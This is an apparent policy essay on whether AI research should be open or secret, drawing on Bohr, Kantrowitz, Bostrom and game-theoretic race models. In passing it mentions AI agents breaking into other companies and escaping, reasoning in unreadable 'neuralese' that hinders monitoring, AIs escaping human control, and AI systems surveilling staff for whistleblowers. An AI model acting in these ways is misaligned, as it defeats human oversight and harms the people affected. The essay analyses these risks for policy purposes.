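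In March 1945 Bohr called for both universal access to scientific discoveries and international control of every major technical enterprise. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls. Bohr expected inspection to work because producing bomb material took special efforts that were hard to disguise. He also expected countries to find simpler ways of producing it, much as AI developers now find ways to train models with fewer chips.

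By 1948 negotiations at the UN had failed to produce an agreement. Bohr suggested that the United States, which was ahead, should offer full openness to any country that would do the same. He thought the offer was worth making even if others refused it, because a government that refused would be admitting that it doubted its cause could survive public scrutiny.

The weakness of this exposure argument is that other countries can infer from a refusal that a government has something to hide, but not what. They can infer very little if the government hides almost everything, as the Soviet Union did at the time. Secrecy becomes suspicious only after openness has become normal, so the argument applies better to maintaining an open system than to starting one. Kantrowitz called Bohr's wartime attempt to persuade Roosevelt and Churchill a complete failure.

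The Soviet Union did eventually open up. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), held in Copenhagen for the letter's 75th anniversary, the physicist Frank von Hippel describes several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that exposed Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to international scrutiny. He thinks they helped to end the nuclear arms race. The initiatives came from Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's leading technical adviser on arms control, so they may have resulted from Gorbachev's wish for an agreement as much as they helped to bring one about.

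In a 1964 essay quoted in johnw's *bohr sees a second chance and ups*, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, recalled that Bohr valued privacy because people need room to make mistakes and correct them. Bohr thought that only what might threaten the security of the world had to be open to the world. That distinction is harder to make for AI, because the training method behind a dangerous system may also improve a translation service.

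### Kantrowitz and the weapon of openness

Kantrowitz (1989) took the phrase "the weapon of openness" from Bohr and defined it as the strength a society gains by publishing its research, minus what its adversaries gain from reading it. Kantrowitz expected openness to give a net advantage in a long peacetime rivalry, and pointed out that technology had developed fastest in the most open countries.

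The explanation draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's description of science as a process of trying out ideas and eliminating errors. Secrecy interferes with both. A new idea usually has to win support outside an organisation before its leaders will listen to it, which is difficult if outsiders do not know what the organisation is working on. Kantrowitz distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. Critics attack cherished errors in journals and at conferences when science is open, but in a secret project the side with more political power usually wins.

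Kantrowitz thought a team could make a small advance by planning, but that the pace of a large one depends on finding mistakes. This should matter a great deal to a project that aims at superintelligence. A few dozen people working in secret may also be slow to notice that their AI is misaligned, particularly if their leaders have already told the government that it is safe.

The essay's evidence is weaker than its reasoning. Its best example is cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected to open research by a few mathematicians because it might alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes or lead to codes that the NSA could not break. Kantrowitz concluded that the NSA expected foreign secret programmes to miss what a few people working in the open would find, and wondered whether the NSA might be missing things too. But the NSA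 probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, years before open researchers published it. Private companies also often develop successful products in secret.

Kantrowitz made an exception for emergencies, and it may well cover a superintelligence project. He reasoned that the corruption secrecy encourages takes time to spread, so a new organisation can work well in secret for a while if its staff bring good habits from an open culture, as the scientific organisations of the Second World War did. A covert AI project would probably be new, would recruit from companies whose researchers are used to arguing with each other, and might need to last only a few years, so secrecy might not have time to ruin it.

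Kantrowitz also proposed open research programmes with no connection to secret ones, partly to give early warning of what an adversary might have discovered. A public laboratory could do this for AI. Even if its papers did not slow an isolated project, they would give governments a better idea of what that project's researchers might already know.

### A simple model of pooling

A small illustrative model can test the pooling argument. Suppose that *n* equal rivals together make *A* units of research progress a year. An isolated project makes *s* units a year and can read a fraction *f* of what the rivals share. They all start at the same level.

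If the rivals work apart and keep their results to themselves, each advances by *A*/*n* a year. The loner leads when:

s > A/n

If they pool their research, every member advances by *A*, and the loner advances by *s* + *fA*. The loner now leads when:

s > (1 − f)A

Pooling makes things harder for the isolated project only if the second requirement is higher than the first, which means *f* must be below 1 − 1/*n*. With five rivals, that limit is 0.8. The AI Futures Project's rough estimates put *f* at 0.67 if developers publish nearly everything and 0.14 if they confine researchers to a guarded site.

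| Arrangement among five rivals | What the loner must achieve alone to lead | Yearly progress of a loner as productive as one rival |
|---|---|---|
| Working apart | More than 0.20A | 0.20A, level with each rival |
| Pooling, f = 0.14 | More than 0.86A | 0.34A, against the pool's A |
| Pooling, f = 0.67 | More than 0.33A | 0.87A, against the pool's A |
| Pooling, f = 1 | Anything above zero | 1.20A, against the pool's A |

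An isolated project that is as good as any one of the rivals in the pool, and can read 67% of the pool's research, would progress 13% more slowly than the pool. If it could read only 14%, it would progress about a third as fast as the pool. If it could read everything, it would move ahead, because it would have the pool's work as well as its own. Sharing research only among members therefore deters isolation more than publishing it does, because outsiders get much less of the benefit.

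Assuming that researchers are confined is optimistic for a real membership scheme. If they go home at night, the estimated leakage rises to about 47%. An isolated project would then need 0.53*A* to lead, which is still much more than it would need if the research were published.

The limit also depends on the number of rivals. If the United States and China each ran one closed project, *n* would be 2 and the limit would fall to 0.5. Publishing at 67% leakage would then lower the loner's requirement from 0.5*A* to 0.33*A*. A deal to publish research between only two large projects could therefore help a third country's secret project, while the same deal among five companies would hinder it slightly.

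Two of the model's assumptions could change these results. One is that nothing leaks while the rivals work apart. Suppose each developer, including the loner, already learns 67% of what the others discover, through staff who change jobs, published papers and spying. Each of the five rivals then advances by about 0.74*A* a year, and the loner needs only 0.07*A* of its own to keep up. Pooling raises the requirement to 0.33*A*, about five times as much. Publication therefore helps a loner much less if it could already steal most of the research.

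The other assumption is that rivals who share continue to do as much research as before. With five rivals and 67% leakage, the isolated project ends up better off than before if sharing cuts the rivals' total progress by more than about 39%. This could well happen under Plan A, which aims to slow algorithmic progress. The pooling argument holds only if the rivals who share make fast progress, but under the incentive argument it is a success if developers put less effort into new methods. Plan A therefore cannot rely much on shared research leaving an isolated project behind, and depends more on controlling chips.

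### When a private discovery stops paying

The AI Futures Project illustrates the incentive argument with neuralese, a form of AI reasoning that humans cannot read. Each company has a motive to work on it despite the danger, because it might make models more capable and a competitor might develop it first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was seriously attempting it. A company that went ahead anyway would make its model harder to monitor in return for an advantage that its rivals could copy immediately.

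If only government auditors saw the research, a company could keep neuralese from its competitors and would again have a reason to persuade the auditors that it was less dangerous than it sounded. A closed arrangement can remove most of the value of a private discovery, as full publication does, if its members include all the rival developers and their researchers can read each other's work.

An outsider, however, keeps the whole reward for anything it discovers. If every member gives up neuralese, the reward for developing it may even grow, because only the outsider would have it. The incentives that might lead companies inside an open system to stop looking for secret advantages give a project outside it no reason to stop or to join.

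It is also unclear how much companies would cut back their research. Bostrom lists several reasons to keep doing research without exclusive rights to the results. Companies need their own researchers to understand other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, so the inventor has a head start. A new method may also raise the value of something the inventor owns, such as a data centre. Sharing also reduces duplicated work. Bostrom concludes that a rule forcing developers to be more open could speed up progress or slow it down.

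The field's history offers some support for both the pooling argument and the objection to it. Google researchers sped up the whole field by publishing the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it but now keep many of their own methods private, so they gained from Google's openness without matching it.

A developer could do the same on purpose. Bostrom notes that a project can begin in the open and switch to secrecy when AI reaches a critical stage. It would leave with everything the others had shared by then. In the model, a member that secretly prepares to leave has an *f* of 1, regardless of the rules for outsiders. Members could watch for colleagues who stop contributing new results, but a careful defector would keep publishing minor ones.

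### How far a shortage of chips holds a loner back

The model so far counts only ideas, and a loner also needs chips. Under Plan A, governments would hope to locate 98.5% of the world's chips. If one covert project somehow gathered the remaining 1.5%, the declared projects together would have about 66 times as many:

98.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 66

Better methods can make up for missing chips, given time. Anson Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the computing. The time it takes for methods to improve 66-fold is:

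log 66 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.3 years

A covert project that knew every method the declared projects used could therefore build today's best model about 2.3 years after they did. The lag depends on how fast methods improve.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Lag with 66 times fewer chips |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.0 years |
| 3-fold | 3.8 years |
| 6-fold | 2.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years |
| 36-fold | 1.2 years |

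When algorithms improve more slowly, governments have more time between a dangerous capability first appearing in a declared project and a covert project being able to copy it. Faster progress shortens that time, even though the covert project still has only one sixty-sixth as many chips. The shorter lag matters most for capabilities that are just as harmful when someone else had them first, such as designing a pandemic virus. It matters less for a project that wants to overpower everyone else, which has to get ahead of them and cannot do that just by copying.

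The 66-fold figure probably overstates the advantage of the declared projects, because they would not put all their chips into a single effort. If five companies split the 98.5% equally, each would have about 13 times as many chips as the covert project, and the lag would fall to 1.4 years. The companies could learn from each other's experiments, but each would have to train its models on its own chips.

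Most of those chips would also be used to serve customers. 80,000 Hours lists several steps towards Plan A, including a rule that would reserve 80% of computing power for customers and leave 20% for research and development. A covert project has no customers, so it could use all its chips for research. If it did, each of the five companies would have only about 2.6 times as much computing power for research, and the lag would be little more than six months.

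That is close to a worst case, since no single project is likely to obtain every chip that inspectors miss. A project with a tenth of them would be about 3.6 years behind the declared projects combined. Many published methods may also work poorly at a small scale. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks a covert project with smuggled chips could not keep pace. This seems right if the project has a small share of the missed chips, but it is much less certain if the project has most of them.

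Chips also limit how fast the isolated project can make its own discoveries. Kokotajlo has guessed that ten times more computing power would make AI research about three times faster. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, a project with 66 times fewer chips than the pool would do research about a seventh as fast, so *s* would be about 0.14*A*. That is well below the 0.33*A* it would need to take the lead in methods when developers publish and it can read 67% of the pool's work. At 0.14*A*, it would have to read more than about 86% of that work to take the lead.

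### When one last insight is enough

All of these calculations treat progress as steady. Bostrom describes a case in which progress is uneven and openness improves a small group's chance of winning. When development is closed, each group has to make every necessary discovery itself, so its chance of winning grows faster than its size. Its chance grows only roughly in proportion to its size when development is open, because everyone starts from the same ideas and the winner may be whoever adds the final one.

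Bostrom gives no percentages for this, but a hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one group has ten researchers and another has one, and that under closed development a group's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its size. The lone researcher's chance is then 1 in 101, or about 1%. If the field is open and only one insight is missing, the chance is proportional to size alone, so the lone researcher's rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. The larger group will still probably win, but the lone researcher's chance is about nine times as high.

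Bostrom's own toy model, which he considers too simple to be realistic, explains why large groups gain so much from closed development. Each researcher comes up with any given key idea at a rate of *r* a year. In *y* years, a lone researcher has a chance *p* of finding a particular idea, and a group of *n* researchers has a chance *q*:

p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

If AI requires *k* separate ideas, the chances of finding them all are *p*^*k* and *q*^*k*. With a group of ten and *ry* at 0.1, the lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any one idea, and the group has about a 63% chance. If only one idea is missing, the group is about seven times as likely to succeed. If three are missing, the group's chance is 25% and the lone researcher's is less than 0.1%, so the group is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed. Publication helps the lone researcher by reducing the number of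 ideas still to find.

A small group could succeed this way only if enough chips are already available to run the new method, a situation Bostrom calls a hardware overhang. The final idea could then set off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems design better AI systems. If chips are the bottleneck instead, sharing the algorithms makes computing power more decisive, and a small group loses. Bostrom did not know which situation would arise. Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations makes an overhang easier to imagine. But Anthropic has a great deal of computing power for experiments, and nobody has shown that a small group could have found the same methods without it.

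Some critics of Plan A expect researchers to discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. These critics would restrict the publication of new methods and station American and Chinese researchers in each other's laboratories. The AI Futures Project would rather steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks. It worries that restricting what researchers can say would worsen public judgement of the risks.

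Sharing such a method only among members would not remove the danger either. If the American and Chinese governments both knew how to build superintelligence with a few chips, each could do so without the other noticing. Third countries would be shut out, but either member could run an isolated project itself. Sharing among members therefore works best while powerful AI still requires a large data centre.

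### What large projects have managed to hide

The Manhattan Project is the best-known secret research project. Its leaders hid it from Congress, partly because they feared that Congress would cut off the money, but Soviet spies learned key information about it. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, remarks that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did. This is only one case, and a biased one, since nobody can count the projects that are still secret.

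*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would also be very hard to hide from a rival state. Satellites would show huge data centres being built, and foreign intelligence services could monitor electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Stricter security would be expensive and might put off the most talented staff. It would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, where a single attack could destroy it.

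Secrecy would not give the project a safe lead even if it worked, because rivals who fear a decisive military advantage may attack before the project is finished. If spies get in, rivals can copy the research and keep up. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be easier to hide if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing, which would weaken their case that rivals could detect it.

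Openness can also remove a state's reason to start a secret project. Katzke and Futerman describe a choice between two states as a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side is holding back, restraint is the better choice when:

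10p > 2p + (1 − p)

This is true whenever *p* is above one in nine. Even imperfect inspections and shared research could provide that much confidence. But the threshold is low because the scores assume that winning alone is much worse than mutual restraint, since superintelligence might escape control or destroy democracy in the country that built it. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence might score winning alone at 12, and would then race regardless of what it believed about the other side.

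Katzke and Futerman give another example, in which the US government does race. Its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. They regard the two outcomes as equally bad, so they go ahead. Openness would change their decision only if it lowered their estimate of the chance that China will build superintelligence to below 10%.

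Kokotajlo worries more about secrets a company keeps from the public. He estimated that the public usually hears about a new capability three to nine months after it first exists, and expected the delay to grow once AI could do most AI research, because company leaders would fear a public backlash and faster competition. He thought they would probably tell the White House, since a president already involved would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to shut the project down. A few dozen people might then decide whether the AI was safe and whose orders it should follow.

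He used to oppose openness because he expected it to intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that the Chinese government would find out what was happening anyway. If he is right, secrecy mostly keeps information from the people who might object and does little to slow China.

AI may also make it easier to keep a breakthrough secret. A company could replace much of its research staff with AI systems and keep a very small human team to direct them. It could record everything those systems did, erase their memories and use other AIs to watch the remaining employees for signs of whistleblowing. Selling weaker models would bring in money, and the data centres that served them would look much like data centres where AI systems do research. If an employee spoke out, many people might dismiss the warning as more hype.

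A company like this would be isolated but not covert, since only the pace of its progress would be secret, and a rival's spies might discover that too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. In the pooling model, an isolated project that loses half its discoveries to the pool has to make twice as many to stay ahead. But Rendall and colleagues also warn that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A government could know exactly where a project was located and still badly misjudge how close it was to superintelligence.

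Kokotajlo wants companies to promise openness about their progress before they reach that point. Once a model passed agreed scores, its developer would publish the best results of its internal models and keep an up-to-date safety case open to public comment. At least ten thousand outside researchers could test every model the company was still using, under heavy monitoring. Companies would not have to publish their weights or most efficient training methods, so this would help an isolated project much less than total research transparency would. The arrangement would expose a company that broke its promise, but a covert project would have made no promise, so governments would still have to find it through its chips, its electricity use or someone who worked there.

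## Whether openness makes the race and misuse more dangerous

Sharing research may help developers outpace a project that shares nothing, but it also narrows the gap in capability between them. Bostrom sees this as a serious danger. If all developers have the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code, they differ mainly in how many chips and how much data they have, so more of them will be near the frontier when someone is about to build superintelligence.

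### A lead that a developer can spend on safety

Developers may be unable to do some safety work in advance, because the right way to control an AI may depend on the details of the system. The developer would then have to finish the system before stopping to build and test the controls, which takes six months in Bostrom's example. A developer with a year's lead can stop for that long and stay ahead, but a less careful rival will probably overtake one with only a month's lead.

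Leads are already short. Anthropic and OpenAI have the same score on Epoch AI's index, and Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at around six months. If either company stopped for six months, it could fall behind the other almost at once. If all American companies stopped together for that long, they would use up their whole lead over China. Openness can hardly narrow the gap between the American companies any further, but it could close the gap with China. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by at least six weeks suggests that a leader can stop briefly even in a close race, though six weeks is only about a quarter of the time in Bostrom's example.

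A larger group of close competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. Suppose each developer near the frontier has an independent 10% chance of being willing to build superintelligence without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one of them is willing is:

Five developers: 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Twenty developers: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Bostrom gives no such figures but makes the same point, and adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree on restraint.

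Safety might also make an AI less capable. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. In a close race, a developer could not accept this slowdown, but with a large lead it could do so for a while and use the time to find a better method or to get others to agree not to launch the unsafe version.

A handicap of this size would be a problem even for Plan A, because a 66-fold advantage in computing power over a covert project would not make up for running a hundred times slower. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a project that ignores safety could gain more from published methods than its small share of chips suggests.

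Bostrom is less worried about openness speeding up AI in general, since he expects that effect to be modest. But openness might speed up some kinds of research more than others. Safety research is probably fairly open anyway, so more openness would help other kinds of research more.

### What racing teams know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry about cutting corners into a mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

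score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is *s*, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and suppose that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. The risk depends on what they know:

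- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both take complete precautions, because a slightly better chance of winning does not justify the extra danger. The risk is zero.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best choice is a safety level of half one's capability. The stronger team chooses 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.4. The stronger team has to match that score and can keep a safety level of only 0.2. It still wins, but with an 80% risk of disaster.

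Full information is not always so harmful. If the weaker team's capability were 0.2, the stronger team would see that it had a large lead and take complete precautions. If it knew only its own capability, it would still run a 20% risk. Information therefore helps when teams are far apart and hurts when they are close. The formulas in the paper give these average risks over all possible capabilities, with µ at 2:

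| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is known, the winner's safety level follows a simple rule, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead ÷ enmity

Publishing research shrinks the lead, as Bostrom fears. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. By this rule, sharing makes the winner more careful only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead. For example, if sharing halves the lead, enmity has to fall by more than half.

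The model's prediction is too extreme, however. Anthropic and OpenAI both know that they are about level, so under this rule they would take no precautions, yet they clearly take some. One reason may be that a slightly higher score does not guarantee victory in a real race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by skipping precautions.

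This can reverse the effect of information. In the main example, if small leads usually decide the race, it is more dangerous when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Otherwise, it is less dangerous. The effect reverses at about the point where a team 0.2 ahead in score wins 77% of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think luck matters most early in a race, when nobody is sure what will work, and least near the end. Openness about capabilities may therefore be useful for years and then become dangerous, and it would be hard to tell when that had happened.

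Secrecy has also made races worse. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and discovered that the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. This seems closer to the situation in AI, where OpenAI's agents broke into other companies even though no developer had won the race. Published methods would let more groups run experiments that can go wrong in this way.

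### Sharing in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager's draft paper *The IAEA Solution* (2022) treats knowledge as something a leader can trade. In their model, two states compete over many rounds, and one starts ahead. A state that pays for research may gain a step of knowledge, but may also cause an accident that hurts both. A state reaches transformative AI at a level of knowledge that neither state knows in advance, which brings it a large, lasting benefit and harms the other.

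The leading state and the lagging state can make a deal. The laggard does no research of its own, and each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one step of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both return to racing permanently. The deal lowers risk because only the leader runs dangerous experiments, and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tried.

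Whether the deal holds depends partly on how much ordinary AI advances are worth. If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without receiving anything. If they are worth more, and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the deal holds only when the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states keep the deal when the gap is two steps. At one step the laggard would rather try to overtake the leader, and at three the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. If ordinary advances are worth too much, both states race regardless of the gap.

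The deal can also fail because the stakes are too low. In the same example, if losing does only a quarter as much harm, the leader is unwilling to share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough to make sharing worthwhile.

Paying the laggard money sometimes works too, but the gap grows while the laggard does no research, so the leader eventually has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this may refuse the deal. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can sometimes survive even if one side cannot see whether the other is cheating.

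The paper's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The paper also cites evidence that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, so this kind of sharing can backfire.

The United States and China do not seem well suited to such a deal. China would have to stop its own research and let the United States reach superintelligence first. That is a lot to ask when ordinary AI is already very valuable and China is only months behind, probably close enough to hope to overtake. The deal looks more realistic for a third country that could start a serious project but has not yet.

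### Whether a common pace answers Bostrom

The two models lead to different conclusions partly because they describe different kinds of openness. Armstrong and colleagues examine what happens when teams know how capable their rivals are, while Stafford and Trager examine what happens when a leader shares some of its technology on conditions.

They also give the competitors different choices. In the first model, teams race once, cannot make binding promises, and each decide how careful to be. In the second, states meet repeatedly, can punish broken promises, and decide whether to do research at all, but have no separate choice about safety. Stafford and Trager add that the harm from information in the earlier model depends on teams knowing exactly what they must do to beat each other, which developers of advanced AI do not yet know.

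Their result therefore supports selective sharing but does little to support publication. A leader can stop sharing with a partner that cheats, but it cannot withdraw a published method. Publication also gives the laggard everything at once, which closes the gap the deal is meant to preserve.

A common pace enforced by governments is a better answer to Bostrom. If every developer has to stop for the same six months, none loses its place by doing the safety work, so narrow gaps between developers matter much less. Plan A's shared ceiling on capability is meant to work this way. But the ceiling has to bind every developer that could overtake the others, and governments have to recognise in time that the pause is necessary.

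A pause alone would not be enough if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Governments would have to keep the faster, unsafe version off the market until someone found a better method, which might take years.

Openness would also make the agreement's failure more dangerous. Developers that had published everything would start racing again from roughly the same position, and none would have a lead it could use for safety work. Plan A gives its own deal only about even odds of surviving ten years intact. It would be safer to get the limits working before publishing the most powerful methods, because governments cannot reverse publication.

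### Musk and Sutskever on an open OpenAI

OpenAI's founders disagreed about openness from the beginning, and some contradicted themselves. When they announced the organisation in December 2015, Elon Musk argued that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no person or small group could have a monopoly on its power. Sam Altman added that most people are good, so their many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor's AI in check.

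Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argues that open research would let the most careless person in the world set the pace of AI development. The essay describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes the design before finishing the tests, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

In the essay, the blogger accepts that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, but worries most about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from modest to superhuman ability too quickly for anyone to respond. The blogger now writes Astral Codex Ten and supports Plan A, which would publish algorithms but keep weights secret and limit the pace of AI development.

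*OpenAI Email Archives* reproduces an exchange that began on 2 January 2016, when someone whose name is redacted sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would "make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, and Musk agreed. Sutskever argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and a hard takeoff is possible, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a huge amount of hardware. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, even if the company did not share the science.

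Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email after Musk sued the company, to argue that he had known its mission did not require it to open-source AGI. Safety and protecting its business are both possible reasons for OpenAI's later secrecy.

Bostrom's paper explains that this sort of openness does little to reassure rivals. If a developer can stop sharing when AI becomes powerful, its early publications don't credibly commit it to sharing the benefits later.

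Bostrom also doubts that many AIs would keep each other in check. They might all escape human control, and labs that build on the same published code could all reproduce the same flaw. Some technologies may favour the attacker. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protecting against it remains expensive, one bad actor could do enormous harm no matter how many well-meaning people have a good AI.

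### Misuse of open-weight models

So far AI has not had the sudden takeoff that Sutskever feared, and companies have released the weights of many strong models. But misuse can be dangerous without a takeoff. How dangerous it is depends on what a model can help someone do today and whether its developer can still stop them.

A company can block a user or repair a safeguard while it keeps a model's weights private, but it can't do either once people have downloaded them. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that users can cheaply retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards. Users may also weaken safeguards by accident when adapting a model to a new task, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences offer little protection. Meta prohibited military use in its licence, but Chinese military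 researchers allegedly used its models.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warn against taking this as proof of safety, because the models keep improving and nobody systematically checks whether they have crossed a dangerous threshold. They also see benefits, including scientific research and wider access to AI, but found few studies measuring the economic effect of open weights in particular.

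Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to eight months, which gives governments some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill in January, people might be able to download a model with the same skill between April and September. Governments could use those months to strengthen defences or to decide whether such a model should be released, but only if they learn about the skill in January.

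Özcan and colleagues propose graded release. Developers would open a model only with credible evidence that they can manage its risks, and the most capable models would face the strictest tests. This is more permissive than Plan A, which would ban companies from releasing weights. Grading also makes more sense than treating all open models alike, because they differ so much. Among the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest.

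The tests would have to cover what a model can do without its safeguards, because some users will strip them out. They would also need to apply in more than one country. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so a scheme that bound only Western developers would miss the models that most need testing. The Paris Call does not solve this problem, because it sets no threshold for release and China has not signed it.

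### Where China and two American companies drew the line

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

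The exemption for public technology is sensible, since no licence can recall a model that people around the world already have. Licensing new open-source exports matters more because it could give Chinese officials a chance to examine a model before release, as graded release requires. Whether this makes anyone safer will depend on what they look for. They might test whether the model could help with biological weapons, or they might only ask whether China would lose a commercial advantage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

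Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and passwords, and told the US government. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

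The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser disagreed with slowing the research. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. This seems right, given how closely other developers follow the leaders. Secrecy may allow months to replace a weak method, but the people who have to replace it need to know that it is weak.

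They work in many countries, and the US government has reason to keep a weakness secret, since it could use it to spy on others. An international body could help by receiving such findings in confidence, warning the people who maintain the affected systems in every country, and setting a date for publication. The body would also become a very attractive target for spies, so it should probably hold as few technical details as it can.

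### Which information is safe to share

Openness is easiest to justify for safety methods. Bostrom considers sharing them clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because an incapable model fails visibly while an unsafe one may seem fine for a long time. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism.

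Rivals may still find it hard to pass these methods on. *Keep your enemies safer* finds that states have shared nuclear safety technology in some cases but not others, even though an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere would threaten everyone. Complex methods depend on practical knowledge that is hard to write down, and scientists need to trust each other before they can explain it without giving away secrets. The same is probably true of AI. Any developer can copy a published test, but adopting a system for monitoring AI agents may take weeks of work with the engineers who built it.

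Developers can also publish their goals and governance rules at little risk. Bostrom expects this to build trust, and a rival that thinks it will benefit from another developer's success has less reason to cut corners. This corresponds to lower enmity in the model of racing teams. But a published goal is only a promise, so outsiders would still need a way to check what the developer trains its models to do.

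Incident reports are nearly as safe to publish if companies leave out weaknesses until the people affected have had time to fix them. An account of how agents escaped from one company helps every other company that runs agents.

Information about capabilities is more disputed. Governments need it to prepare, but rivals can also learn from it that a developer is close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but proof that an American company had nearly built it might change that. Developers could give detailed results to an international body and publish only what people need to protect themselves, although a member government might start racing because of what it learned there.

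The case for publishing training methods and code depends on whether governments can enforce a common pace and find most of the chips. Publishing weights is riskier, because anyone who downloads a dangerous model can use it without training anything, and a later agreement cannot undo the release.
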